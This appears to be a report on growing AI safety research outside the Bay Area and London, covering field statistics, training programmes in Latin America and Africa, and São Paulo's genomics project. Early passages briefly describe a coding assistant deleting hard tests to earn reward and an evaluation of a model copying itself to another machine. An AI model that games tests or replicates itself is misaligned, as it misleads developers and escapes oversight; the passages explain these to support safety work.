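# Building AI safety research capacity outside the major AI hubs

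## What a research field needs, and where AI safety research is done now

AI safety research studies how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It covers how to make AI models pursue the goals people intend, how to test what the models can do, and the technical side of governance, such as how to check whether a company follows a rule. The field is young and has grown fast. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the papers accepted at a group of AI and AI ethics conferences in 2020 (34 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (1,282 papers), according to *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how the field treats race.

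A large part of this work happens in AI hubs, the cities or regions where the companies that build the most advanced models, the safety organisations, their funders and the senior researchers cluster. The San Francisco Bay Area and London are the usual examples. Clustering lets a young researcher in Berkeley change employers without moving and hear about results months before publication, which a researcher in Bogotá or Nairobi mostly cannot do. But people use the models everywhere, often in languages and settings that few employees in the hubs know, and a government without its own experts has to rely on what a foreign company says a model will do.

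So there is a case for building independent expertise in Latin America, Africa and Asia, but it is much less clear how to do it. The oldest safety programmes in Latin America began only in 2022, too recently to show which will last. Most of the firm evidence comes from genomics, physics and other sciences in middle-income countries, which have a longer record of success and failure.

### Alignment and evaluation

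Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant by rewarding it each time a program passes its tests. The model may learn to delete the difficult tests, because that earns the same reward as fixing the program. Alignment researchers look for training methods that leave fewer gaps between the reward and what developers intended, and for ways to detect when a model has learned the wrong aim.

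Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves when asked to do harm or left to act on its own. One well-known concern is whether a model could copy itself to another computer without human help. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes that METR, a research institute in Berkeley, specialises in tests of this ability. In a simple version, the evaluators put the model in a sealed network, give it access to its own files and tell it to start a working copy on a second machine. They divide the job into steps (find the machine, get a login, transfer the files, run the copy), repeat the attempt many times and record how far the model gets. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or instructions, and it takes experience to tell which.

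Some writers define the field more broadly. In *A new writing series*, which introduces commentaries from Africa, Latin America and other regions for the Brookings Institution, Okolo (2025) counts algorithmic bias and ordinary reliability as part of AI safety. She also argues that the dominant discussion focuses more on abstract future scenarios than on harms people already suffer. A map of the field based on a broad definition includes many more universities in many more countries.

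### The parts of research capacity

Research capacity means the people, posts, money, equipment and contacts that let a place choose research questions and answer them without outside direction. Independence is the most important part of this definition, because a laboratory can have salaries, computers and well-connected staff and still carry out a programme that somebody in another country designed.

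Trained people are the easiest part of a research field to count, but they are also easy to miscount. A course with 200 graduates has not produced 200 researchers, so it is better to count the people who have finished a research project and the much smaller number who can supervise one. Even within the hubs, headcounts are rough. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes several weeks spent trying to list every safety organisation with its staff and spending. The same people kept appearing in senior or advisory roles at several organisations, while contractors, including the one who wrote the notes, did not appear at all. Other organisations do safety work only part of the time. One incubator for young researchers devotes an estimated 10 to 25% of its effort to AI risk, and it is unclear how many of its staff should be counted.

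Paid posts need a separate count because a student on a six-month stipend and a professor with a permanent chair each add one to a headcount. The useful figures are contract lengths and the share of salaries that comes from an institution's regular budget.

The amount of money a field receives each year matters, as do the number of independent sources and the share that comes from the largest. Some of these figures can be calculated from Manifund's *Trace*, a public database of AI safety grants, but it can only include what funders disclose. Many figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders, are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders also give to one another.

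Equipment in this field means computing power and access to models. It can be measured by hours of use on specialised chips, and by which models a researcher can inspect and which they can only query. National statistics are a weak substitute for these measures, because a laboratory in Lagos with a good grant can rent chips in Virginia. They do reflect a real disadvantage, however. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres, and that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide.

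Joint papers, invitations and visits are evidence of contact between researchers. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on AI bias, mapped co-authorship and found that collaboration is mostly among a few Western countries. Joint papers are an imperfect record of contact, because the conversations that get someone a job or an early look at a result seldom lead to co-authorship.

Freedom to choose questions is the hardest part to measure, and there is no direct measure of it. First authorship suggests who led a project. It also helps to know whether the researchers proposed the topic before a funder announced a call for it, and whether the project would continue if its largest funder withdrew. None of this evidence is conclusive. For example, a researcher in Buenos Aires may work on a topic that is popular in Berkeley because she thinks it is the most important one.

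### Where the papers, people and money are

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* has the broadest count of publications. Its tables cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. An article counts for a country if at least one author works at an organisation there.

| Country | Articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 |
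| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 |

Canada, Australia, France, Italy and Japan fill the rest of the top ten, which includes no country in Latin America or Africa. All the shares are probably too low, because some articles lack information on where their authors work. India's output grew almost sixteenfold, yet its articles attract about a quarter as many citations as American ones. This is partly because most of the Indian articles are recent and have had little time to collect citations. But among a much smaller set of heavily cited articles, India's share falls to 2%, while Singapore, absent from the overall top ten, has 3%.

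These tables are based on roughly 56,000 articles, which implies a very wide definition of safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts more narrowly and gives a much smaller field of about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022. Some 600 did technical research and 500 did other work. The organisations are small, with 31 staff listed at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, a London company that tests models for deceptive behaviour. A department in São Paulo or Bangalore could, in principle, match those headcounts.

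This estimate probably overstates how geographically concentrated the field is. The analyst started from a list of organisations already known to be in the field, and conceded in a reply to a reader that the search had missed some others. This method tends to miss new groups in distant places, but the published count is not enough to tell how much that skews the estimate.

AI safety research is also growing in China, outside the two English-speaking cities where the field is concentrated. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks Chinese safety work, counted 57 papers on the safety of the most advanced models in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the groups that produced them are in universities. China also has a large pool of AI researchers to draw on. Carnegie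 Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025 and found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% three years earlier. No Indian institution was among the top institutions in either year. Okolo estimates that African researchers contribute less than 0.05% of publications at AI conferences.

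The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how unevenly research is spread across countries. It is 0 when every country produces the same amount and approaches 1 when one country produces everything. *Whose fairness?* reports a coefficient of 0.78 for first-authored papers on AI bias across 52 countries, with the United States producing 48.7% of the papers. The 52 exclude countries that published nothing, and including those would raise the coefficient. AI bias research is a neighbouring field to AI safety, and its scholars often discuss including other regions.

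Money appears to be more concentrated than people. Redwood Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley, runs on a $36 million grant (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*) from Coefficient Giving, the American philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. That is about 45 times the same funder's grants for building safety capacity in all of Latin America, which come to roughly $800,000 by one regional estimate. The true ratio could be different, because Coefficient Giving also makes grants that it does not publish, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has no total for them. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million in new money for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. However, "middle power" refers to political weight, so rich countries such as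 Canada can compete for the same grants.

The hubs can shift. Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) describes Britain's growing influence through its cluster of safety organisations. But Britain started with rich universities and a major AI company, Google DeepMind, already in London, so a middle-income country without these can learn little from Britain's rise about how to start.

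### Basalla's three stages

Historians have long argued over how science takes root in new places. The American historian George Basalla gave the most famous answer in *The Spread of Western Science*, published in the journal *Science* in 1967. He described three overlapping stages.

At first, a country is a source of material. European naturalists arrive, collect plants, minerals and measurements, and take them home to analyse. A loose modern counterpart would be a foreign laboratory that buys recordings in a local language and does all the research elsewhere.

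Basalla called the next stage colonial science. At this stage there are local scientists, but they train abroad or from foreign books, work on problems that foreign scientists have defined, and seek recognition from foreign societies. They are outside the informal circles in which scientists share news of unfinished work. Basalla applied the term to Russia, Japan and the early United States as well as to colonies. He did not mean it as an insult, since he thought that contact with an established tradition gave a small scientific community its best chance to grow.

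In the final stage, scientists struggle to establish an independent tradition. They train mostly in their own country, make a living from research, find colleagues nearby who can judge their work, and open new fields. Basalla listed the tasks this requires: overcoming cultural resistance to science, giving scientists a recognised place in society, settling the relation between science and the state, teaching science at every level, founding national scientific organisations, opening channels of communication, and building a technological base.

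The main objection is that the scheme treats dependence as a phase that passes by itself. Roy MacLeod, a historian of science in the British Empire, argued in 1982 that Basalla had forced very different societies through one sequence and left out the political and economic interests that kept some of them subordinate. This is slightly unfair to Basalla, who offered the model as an aid to discussion and said plainly that the last stage takes effort. But the model does fail to explain how a country could stay in the middle stage for a century, or why anyone at the centre might prefer it there. The Argentine sociologist Pablo Kreimer goes further, describing scientists who join international networks to work on themes that others have already set.

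If Basalla is right, a funder can send young people abroad, pay for joint projects and wait for local research to become independent. If his critics are right, the same spending can prolong dependence by making it more comfortable, unless somebody also pays for local posts and lets local researchers choose the questions.

### Measuring whether a programme worked

Choosing between such views requires evidence of whether a grant, a visit or a conference changed anything. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot show this, because a growing field would have grown without the programme too. Much of the best evidence from older sciences therefore uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group the programme affected with the change in a similar group it did not affect.

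In this invented example, City A receives a research grant programme and City B does not. The table shows how many papers each city's researchers publish per year.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A (grants) | 10 | 22 | +12 |
| City B (no grants) | 8 | 14 | +6 |

An enthusiastic funder would claim 12 extra papers. But City B gained six without any grants, so City A would presumably have gained about six anyway. The estimated effect is what remains:

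(22 − 10) − (14 − 8) = 6 papers per year.

The method assumes that, without the programme, both cities would have changed by the same amount, which economists call parallel trends. The cities can start at different levels. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the programme, so researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in the years before it. If the funder picked City A because it was already speeding up, the estimate is too high. The estimate also depends on whether growth is compared in papers or in percentages. City B grew by 75%. If City A had grown by the same percentage without the programme, it would have reached 17.5 papers, and the programme's effect would be 4.5 papers instead of 6.

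Migration causes a subtler error. A scientist who writes two papers a year might move from City B to City A because of the grants. Without the grants, she would have stayed, City B would have published 16 papers (a gain of eight) and City A would have published 18, for a total of 34. With the grants, the total is 36. The programme therefore added two papers, but the method gives an estimate of six. Any study of research hubs that draw people from elsewhere has to deal with this problem.

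### Latin America in 2026

Latin America has active AI safety communities, of which the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub is probably the largest. Their members publish on central topics in alignment, such as whether a model's written reasoning shows what it is actually doing. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil have built a test that sends models harmful requests in English and Portuguese. Yet a June 2026 survey of the region found no university laboratory for technical alignment with its own faculty posts and computing power. Much of the work from Buenos Aires comes from conference workshops and hackathons, short contests in which teams build something over a few days. National science councils in the region fund AI research in general but have no identifiable budget for safety, and no government there runs a working AI safety institute.

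The survey sorts what people in the region are doing about this into three strategies. Some take fellowships and jobs in established northern laboratories and think tanks and try to influence the field from inside. Others build separate capacity because they think a region cannot shape a technology it does not possess. Chile's national AI centre coordinates the clearest example, LatamGPT, an open model that uses text from across the region, but the survey found no systematic safety tests of it. The third strategy, which the survey's Brazilian author prefers, is to adapt northern methods to local conditions and send back findings that the north needs. The Goiás test, for example, applies a standard technique to Brazilian minority groups. The author calls this strategy *antropofagia*, cultural cannibalism, after the Brazilian modernists of the 1920s who proposed to devour foreign influences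 and turn them into something of their own.

The strategies build different parts of capacity. Joining northern institutions produces skilled people with excellent contacts, but the posts and budgets stay in the north. Building separate capacity puts equipment and jobs in the region, but it is expensive and may produce a model without any safety research. Adaptation is cheap and can start at once, but the method, and often the question, still comes from somewhere else. Some people in the region also doubt the premise. One who has studied career choices in Chile concluded that most of the strongest opportunities to reduce AI risk are in the United States, China, Britain and the European Union. That may well be correct for a 23-year-old choosing a first job this year, but a university or government planning what to build over the next fifteen years needs to know which conditions turn scattered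 interest into lasting expertise.

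## Training programmes and what became of their participants

New AI safety communities usually start with training, because a volunteer can offer it with a borrowed room and a reading list. Latin America and Africa now have enough programmes to follow participants from a first course to a first job. Few participants have reached that first job, and nobody has shown how many of them needed the training to get it.

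### From a first course to a first job in Buenos Aires

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) offers the most complete sequence of steps. Students new to the field start with the 13-week course described in BAISH's *AI Safety Fundamentals*. Each week, they spend two to three hours on material from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that writes AI safety courses, and meet on Friday afternoon to discuss it. They spend the last four weeks on a small project with a mentor. To get a certificate, students must attend seven of the nine discussions and finish the project. The course takes about 65 hours and requires good English.

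Students who want to do technical work can then join a weekly workshop. According to BAISH's *AIS Research Workshop*, participants discuss a recent safety paper and write code to reproduce its method. Replication suits beginners because somebody has already shown that the experiment can work. Papers tend to leave out small decisions, such as how the researchers worded a prompt or which answers they discarded, so a student who gets a different result has to find out which decision caused the difference.

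After some practice at hackathons, advanced students can apply to AISAR, a mentored fellowship. Scholars work 20 hours a week for six months, and the programme pays them $600 a month plus a computing budget, according to BAISH's *Our Programs*. Six scholars took part in the second half of 2025, and the second edition has room for 15. AISAR grew out of a fellowship abroad. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, reports that Agustín Martínez Suñé, a 2024 fellow, began setting up a scholarship programme for Argentina as a direct result of the fellowship.

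BAISH says it has helped at least five members into full-time safety jobs and 20 into outside programmes. The five include some of its own directors. Two of the three employers it names, 80,000 Hours and Apart Research, mostly advise or train other newcomers. The 20 people seem to have taken about 25 places, since some attended more than one programme. Eight of those places were at ML4Good, another short course.

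BAISH's 250 "members" are people in a WhatsApp group, so dividing the five who got jobs by 250 gives a misleading rate of 2%. BAISH has also described its community as two chat groups of more than 190 and 140 people, without saying how many belong to both. Its monthly events are a better guide to its size. They draw 50 to 80 people, about half of them newcomers. Just over 80 people have taken a course, which would make the rate 6%, but any directors among the five may have taught the courses instead of taking them.

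BAISH's publications similarly tell us little about its students. All seven works it lists, dated June to November 2025, appeared before the first AISAR fellowship ended. They are three hackathon entries, two preprints, a workshop paper and a master's thesis. BAISH's two co-founders, Luca De Leo and Eitan Sprejer, are each an author of three, and only the thesis has neither as an author, so the list is mainly evidence of what the founders can do.

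### One hackathon at 17 sites

Many more people try a hackathon than a fellowship. On 19–21 June 2026, Apart Research held one at 17 sites across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages on technical safety, security, responsible AI or governance. They submitted 216 reports, about 129 from teams at the sites and the rest from remote participants. Judges awarded six prizes and seven honourable mentions.

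The Bogotá event had the best results. Its organiser, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, prepared it in six weeks and used AI agents to build the website and find speakers. The event drew 179 applicants for about 40 places. The organiser accepted around 60, expecting some to drop out, and 33 came. They produced 11 reports, which won two prizes and two honourable mentions. One winning project was a dataset of attacks that Colombian armed groups carried out with modified commercial drones.

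Some of this success came from selection. Applicants to the Bogotá site had to name a problem they wanted to work on and say how they would begin, and the organiser chose participants based on their answers. The prizes were also split by region, with three for Latin America, so Bogotá's reports did not compete for them with New Delhi's 21, none of which won. The global ranking is better evidence, and six of Bogotá's 11 reports were in its top fifth. Buenos Aires, which has a much more established community, had three of its seven reports in the top fifth and won no award. With so few reports per city, the cities' order could easily change next year.

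The two Mexican sites, in Mérida and Guadalajara, had almost no selection. AI Safety México's *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* reports 106 registrations, 65 participants (three of them online) and 19 projects, although Apart's catalogue lists only 14 for the two cities. No participant had done AI safety research before. Many arrived expecting to build a product. The organisers discovered this misunderstanding in a three-hour practice round on the first day, early enough for mentors to redirect the teams. One project, on how a middle power can regulate AI to protect its sovereignty, earned a place in Apart's fellowship for further work.

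Of the 19 Mexican projects, one reached the global top fifth and four the top half, which AI Safety México considers notable. A typical 19 projects from the competition would have included about four in the top fifth and nine or ten in the top half, so the Mexican teams scored below average. This is to be expected from beginners and is not a reason to cancel the event, but it makes it harder to accept the organisers' conclusion that experience mattered less than they had thought.

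The AI Safety Group at UC Chile held an earlier event for beginners, which it called a "Thinkathon" to attract people who could not program. Forty people came in person and ten joined online, and more than half were about to start their first year at university. The organisers offered easy problems alongside two open research questions, one of them how to build an AI system that does not resist being switched off. About 77% of the teams chose the open questions and soon got stuck. Nine of the 13 proposals were still on those two questions, but the first and third prizes went to teams that had run small experiments on whether language models answer honestly. The group knew few people in Chile with experience in safety research, so it found mentors abroad to help by video.

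### Condor Camp and the Cape Town fellowship

Residential programmes take fewer people and spend much more on each. Condor Camp brought Brazilian university students together for lectures on alignment and governance, career workshops and exercises with mentors. After three camps, it reported that 4% of its alumni were in AI safety positions, 23% had engaged in safety research and 25% were working on community building. One of its two examples of a position is a fellowship at SPAR, a mentoring programme that BAISH counts as training, so the share in positions might be below 4% by BAISH's definition.

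Condor Camp does not give the number of people behind its percentages, so the 4% with safety jobs could be one person in 25 or three in 75. Its follow-up survey had a 70% response rate. If the 4% comes from that survey and no non-respondents have safety jobs, the true share is 2.8%. It could also be higher than 4%, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it.

Some of the more persuasive results are examples of what alumni went on to do. Two alumni wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network works internally, and started a class on it at their university, FGV in Rio de Janeiro. A university class can reach new students every year without another camp. FGV also reports that seven of its students took part in a later camp, where two earlier participants returned as mentor and facilitator.

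In November 2024 the same organisation held a week-long camp in South Africa for 24 participants. Condor Camp reports that a third of them later applied for entry-level safety positions. All of the applicants passed the first round, and two got further. Two others worked on model evaluations for Britain's AI safety institute through a group in Cape Town. Six started the first university AI safety groups at Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. In both countries, more alumni organised activities for others than found research posts. That makes sense in a new field if some of the people they recruit eventually become researchers.

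The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026, was for people much closer to a research career. Cooperative AI concerns how AI systems interact with one another and with groups of people. AI Safety South Africa ran the programme with the University of Cape Town and others. Over 1,000 people applied, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* puts the acceptance rate at about one in 100. One fellow, Omer Abead, built a test of whether AI agents can tell when it is appropriate to share private information with other agents.

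The ten fellows came from eight countries, only two of which are in Africa (South Africa and Sudan). The Cooperative AI Foundation names eight mentors, none of whom works at an African institution. The programme did give Cape Town staff experience of running a research fellowship, and PIBBSS chose the city for its own three-month fellowship starting in November 2026. But a funder who wants more African researchers should count African fellows separately from the total number who spent three months in Africa.

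### Cost per participant

These are the costs that the organisers' figures allow one to calculate.

| Programme | Length | Participants | Cost per participant | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican hackathon sites | 3 days | 65 | $35 | Venues, prizes, organisers' time |
| Chilean Thinkathon | 4 days | 50 | $35 | Venues, organisers' time |
| Bogotá hackathon site | 3 days | 33 | $104 | Prizes, organiser's time |
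| BAISH courses | 13 weeks | 80 | $190 | Organisers' time |
| Condor Camp South Africa | 7 days | 24 | $2,540 | Salaries of permanent staff |
| AISAR | 6 months, part-time | 6 | $3,600 | Computing, mentors, staff |
| Cape Town fellowship | 3 months | 10 | $20,500 | Mentors' time |

Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. The BAISH course figure assumes that $15,000 in course grants covered all 80 people, though some attended earlier courses. The AISAR figure includes only the stipend. Condor Camp gives its South African spending as $61,004, but the items it lists add up to about $66,400, which would make the cost $2,770 per participant. The Cape Town figure is a budget that AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* set out before the programme began, when the programme had money for only six fellows.

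Even with perfect accounts, the table would not show which programme gives the best value. The hackathons are cheap because people worked unpaid and Apart Research paid for the judging and prizes. In Mexico, 42 organisers, speakers, judges, mentors and volunteers served 65 participants. In Bogotá, the total of about $3,430 includes food, a rented house and some travel, but no pay for the organiser. If the six weeks of preparation were half-time work, paying for them at the $3,000 a month that BAISH budgets for a senior post would add about $2,100 and raise the cost per participant from $104 to $167. The participants also had to pay for their own computing.

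The programmes' costs also cover different things. Three months of full-time work in Cape Town and six months of half-time work in Buenos Aires both come to roughly 520 hours, but the Cape Town programme costs almost six times as much, largely because it pays a stipend that somebody from abroad can live on. UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised $3,000 a month plus flights and accommodation. Stipends make up 46% of the budget and research managers' salaries 9%. AISAR, in Buenos Aires, can pay less because its scholars already live there and can continue their degrees.

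The cost per participant of the Brazilian camps is unknown because the number of participants is missing. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $301,197 to Condor Camp in June 2023, and Good Ventures' *Condor Camp* (2024) records another of $652,465. The two grants total about $954,000, which may be only part of the camps' total cost. This is more than the $800,000 that the regional estimate gives for all the funder's safety grants in Latin America, so the estimate is either too low or leaves out some of this money.

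### How much the surveys prove

Most of the results so far come from organisers who asked their own participants. In Bogotá, 14 of the 16 people (88%) who answered a survey after the hackathon said they were now trying to move into AI safety. Thirty-three people had attended, so the share would be 42% if none of the 17 who didn't answer was trying. The organiser advised readers to treat the figure sceptically, with good reason, because people who have just spent a weekend on something with new friends tend to be enthusiastic about it.

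In Brazil, 82% of participants at the latest Condor Camp thought it unlikely that they would have achieved similar outcomes without it. Condor Camp treats this as a sign of its unique effect, but young people who have just found one route into a field know little about the others. ImpactRio, a student group in Rio de Janeiro, reports that its organisers and members made 11 applications to Condor Camp in a year, eight to ML4Good and five to AI safety research fellowships. Some of the people Condor Camp accepted would presumably have found a place elsewhere.

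Five participants named funding as a barrier to a career in AI safety before the South African camp, and ten did afterwards. This survey result is easier to believe because the organisers can hardly have wanted it. Over the same week, the number who worried about their lack of knowledge fell from 15 to eight. Participants seem to have learned something about the subject and about how few people get paid to work on it.

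Jobs and papers are better measures than enthusiasm, but they need careful definition. A post at an AI company might have nothing to do with safety. One Brazilian organiser has met people who emigrated for fellowships because the arguments for AI safety convinced them, and ended up in jobs making models more capable. A placement can also displace somebody else. If a graduate from Buenos Aires takes a safety job that an equally good candidate from Boston would have filled, her career benefits but the number of safety researchers stays the same.

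### Following the applicants who nearly got in

None of these surveys has a comparison group. People who apply to a safety fellowship are already unusually keen and able, and those selected are even more so, so comparing them with other students would mostly measure differences that existed at the start. A fairer comparison is with the applicants who came closest to getting in. If an organiser ranks applicants by score and accepts the top 60, number 59 and number 62 probably differ very little, so a large gap a year later between applicants just above the cutoff and those just below it would suggest that the programme had an effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

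Suppose a hackathon's organisers follow the last 40 people they accepted and the first 40 they rejected. These numbers are invented except for the attendance rate, which matches Bogotá, where 33 of roughly 60 accepted applicants attended.

| | People | Doing safety research a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and attended | 22 | 7 |
| Accepted but did not attend | 18 | 1 |
| Narrowly rejected | 40 | 4 |

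An ordinary report would say that seven of the 22 participants, or 32%, went on to safety research. But four of the 40 rejected applicants did so without the hackathon, so one would expect about four of the 40 accepted applicants to have done the same. In fact eight did. The hackathon therefore seems to have produced four extra researchers instead of seven:

(8 − 4) ÷ 22 = 18% of those who attended.

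The calculation has to include accepted applicants who did not attend. Excluding them would compare the most committed accepted applicants with all the rejected applicants, committed or not, and would make the hackathon look better than it was. The method also assumes that an offer has no effect on people who do not attend.

With forty people in each group, the difference between 20% and 10% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the data would be consistent with a large benefit or a small harm. To have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference, organisers would need about 200 people in each group. No single site has that many, and the Cape Town fellowship, with ten fellows, would need decades to reach that number. Apart Research could reach it in a few years by pooling applicants from several sites, if every site scored applications in the same way and kept the scores.

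Some of the rejected applicants will join other programmes, as the students in Rio did, which shrinks the measured effect. A funder may not mind, since it usually wants to know what a programme adds to existing opportunities. Response rates are a bigger worry because people who did not get in have little reason to answer a survey. It would be better to look up both groups' jobs and publications in public sources. If the organisers cannot choose between borderline candidates, they could draw lots, which would make the comparison even more reliable.

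This would take little work, because the organisers already have the application forms. But it would measure the programme's effect only on people near the cut-off. A fellowship might do more for a weaker applicant, or much less for a brilliant one who would have succeeded anyway.

### Two closures

Condor Camp has since closed, and so has the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. The fellowship invited people from any country to spend eight weeks there in early 2024 working on a project with a mentor. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, the June 2026 survey, calls these the region's two best-known programmes and says they ended because the field there is thin. Neither organiser seems to have published a fuller explanation.

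Loss of staff is at least as plausible an explanation for the end of Condor Camp as lack of money. One team member left around the time of the South African camp. Renan Araújo, who had worked on the Brazilian camps, is now at IAPS, which the survey counts among the northern institutions that employ Latin American researchers. These departures do not prove why the programme ended, but they show how much of its experience belonged to a few people with other options. Lack of money may also have played a part, but it does not fit Condor Camp especially well. The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder supported safety work, froze many projects in late 2022 and early 2023, but Condor Camp received both of the grants above after that, and the second was the larger.

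Closing a training programme is costly even if it leaves good alumni behind. AISC, which trains newcomers to the field in several countries, argued in a fundraising appeal that rebuilding a programme from nothing after its organisers have taken other jobs costs more than keeping it going. AISC has an obvious interest in saying so, but application forms, lists of reliable mentors and knowledge of which exercises failed do tend to be lost when the people who used them leave.

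### Organisers' time and senior researchers

Applicants are plentiful. Bogotá had more than four for each place and Cape Town about 100. The organiser in Bogotá concluded that the hours one person could spare in the evenings and at weekends had limited the event more than talent or money had. Participants wanted to keep working after the hackathon, but nobody was employed to help them. Chile had a similar problem, where the student group intended to recruit people for its introductory course but was slow to open applications.

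BAISH says it is limited by time and seniority. Sixteen volunteers run it, and its grants so far have covered everyday spending, but their contracts don't allow them to be used for salaries. The directors donated the money for a part-time operations manager and some community managers. These statements come from people seeking funds for salaries, so they would naturally describe salaries as the bottleneck. Still, the number of volunteers and the unfinished follow-up also suggest that it is. At $3,000 a month, a full-time organiser would cost $36,000 a year, about as much as ten hackathons in Bogotá.

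Hiring more organisers would not give the programmes more senior researchers. A beginner can learn to run an experiment from a course, but needs an experienced researcher to recognise, ideally early on, that the experiment cannot answer the question. If each of AISAR's 15 scholars needs two hours of this supervision a week, the programme needs 30 hours a week, which is most of a full-time job. The region's programmes are so new that few of their graduates have had time to become supervisors, and those who could supervise may find better jobs abroad.

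Remote mentors can partly make up for a shortage of local ones. In Bogotá, however, the strongest technical mentors were available only online, and the technical teams said they needed more in-person help. Cape Town combined remote mentors with on-site research managers, which is probably a better arrangement but requires paying salaries. BAISH expects that if its own plan fails, the most likely reason will be that it could not find the right people. It proposes to pay a senior organiser $3,000 a month, the same as the stipend for a fellow in Cape Town, who also gets free accommodation.

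## Building a field around one large project: genomics in São Paulo

Few biologists in Brazil in 1997 could have supervised a genome project. Fernando Reinach, a biochemist at the University of São Paulo, estimated that only two or three people in the country could sequence a genome (read the order of the chemical letters in an organism's DNA). The state research foundation, FAPESP, paid established scientists to learn together by sequencing one bacterium, rather than waiting for students to become supervisors. Their result was on the cover of *Nature* in July 2000.

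São Paulo's genomics effort is probably the best-known case of a middle-income region building a research field quickly. Most accounts of it come from FAPESP or from scientists it funded, so their praise deserves some skepticism.

### Choosing a bacterium

FAPESP's scientific director, the physicist José Fernando Perez, was worried about molecular biology in Brazil. *Tropical statement*, a history in the foundation's own magazine, Pesquisa FAPESP, gives the figures he used. Between 1981 and 1995, Brazil's output of scientific papers grew by a factor of 2.12, compared with 1.35 for the world, but its output in molecular biology grew by a factor of only 1.69, compared with 1.89 for the world. More scholarships abroad seemed unlikely to help. *Fazendo gênero na biologia brasileira* (Osada and Costa, 2008), one of the few studies by outsiders, points out that FAPESP and two federal agencies already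 offered them, and the field had stayed small and scattered.

Perez and Reinach, who advised FAPESP, had been discussing a grant for laboratory equipment. On 1 May 1997 Reinach telephoned Perez and proposed that every laboratory receiving equipment from FAPESP sequence part of the same genome, so that they would all learn the same steps.

The organizers had not yet picked an organism. Its genome had to be large enough to occupy many laboratories but small enough to finish, and Tunes adds in *Os filhos de Xylella* that sequencing it was not to compete with work already under way abroad. According to Andrade (2017), in *Boost for Brazilian science*, the first choice was *Thiobacillus ferrooxidans*, a bacterium used in mining. Then in September Fundecitrus, the citrus growers' fund, offered to join if the project sequenced *Xylella fastidiosa* instead. Insects spread this bacterium from tree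 to tree, and it blocks the trees' water vessels and leaves the fruit small and hard. The disease had reached 34% of the state's orange groves and cost growers an estimated $100 million a year. Nobody had yet sequenced a bacterium that attacks plants.

Nobody in Brazil could grow it either, so Joseph Bové, a French scientist in Bordeaux who could, sent a sample. The DNA came from a litre and a half of culture that a citrus research centre in the interior of the state grew from his sample.

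### How the network worked

FAPESP announced the project on 14 October 1997 and invited laboratories in the state to apply. Accounts of the number that applied range from 70 to 100. Reinach recalled choosing 30: ten that knew something about sequencing, ten from agriculture that knew something about *Xylella*, and ten that knew neither but had good scientists who wanted to learn. Two advisers from Britain and one from Belgium made the selection and supervised the work.

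The laboratories stayed where they were and connected over the internet as the Organization for Nucleotide Sequencing and Analysis (ONSA). Andrew Simpson, a British biochemist at the Ludwig Institute for Cancer Research in São Paulo, coordinated the project and distributed the DNA. He told The Economist (*Fruits of co-operation*, 2000) that a new building would have been slow and expensive, and that dividing the work spread the knowledge more widely.

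Sequencing machines of the time could read only short stretches of DNA, so the project began with 99 longer fragments, which together covered most of the chromosome. Each laboratory received an automatic sequencer, chemicals and some of the fragments. Two laboratories with more experience, Reinach's and that of Paulo Arruda at the University of Campinas, trained the others and helped when they got stuck. The laboratories all sent their data to a bioinformatics centre in Campinas, where computers matched the overlapping stretches and joined them.

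The foreign advisers expected the computing to fail, and one proposed doing it in France. Reinach preferred two young researchers in Campinas, João Setubal and João Meidanis, who had written a textbook on the subject but had never worked on a real genome. They did well, although they had to spend three days restoring the data after an operator upgraded the main computer halfway through.

In less than a year the network had 90% of the sequence, but the last 10% took longer. Simpson had never closed the gaps in a genome, and found that published papers did not explain exactly how to do it. Seven women did most of the gap-closing, and one of them, Anamaria Camargo, closed the last gap by guessing that the bacterium had two copies of a stretch everyone had assumed was single. They finished on 6 January 2000, just under 27 months after the announcement and two months early. *The genome sequence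 of the plant pathogen Xylella fastidiosa* (2000) reported 2,679,305 pairs of letters in the main chromosome and 2,904 probable genes, and suggested functions for 47% of them.

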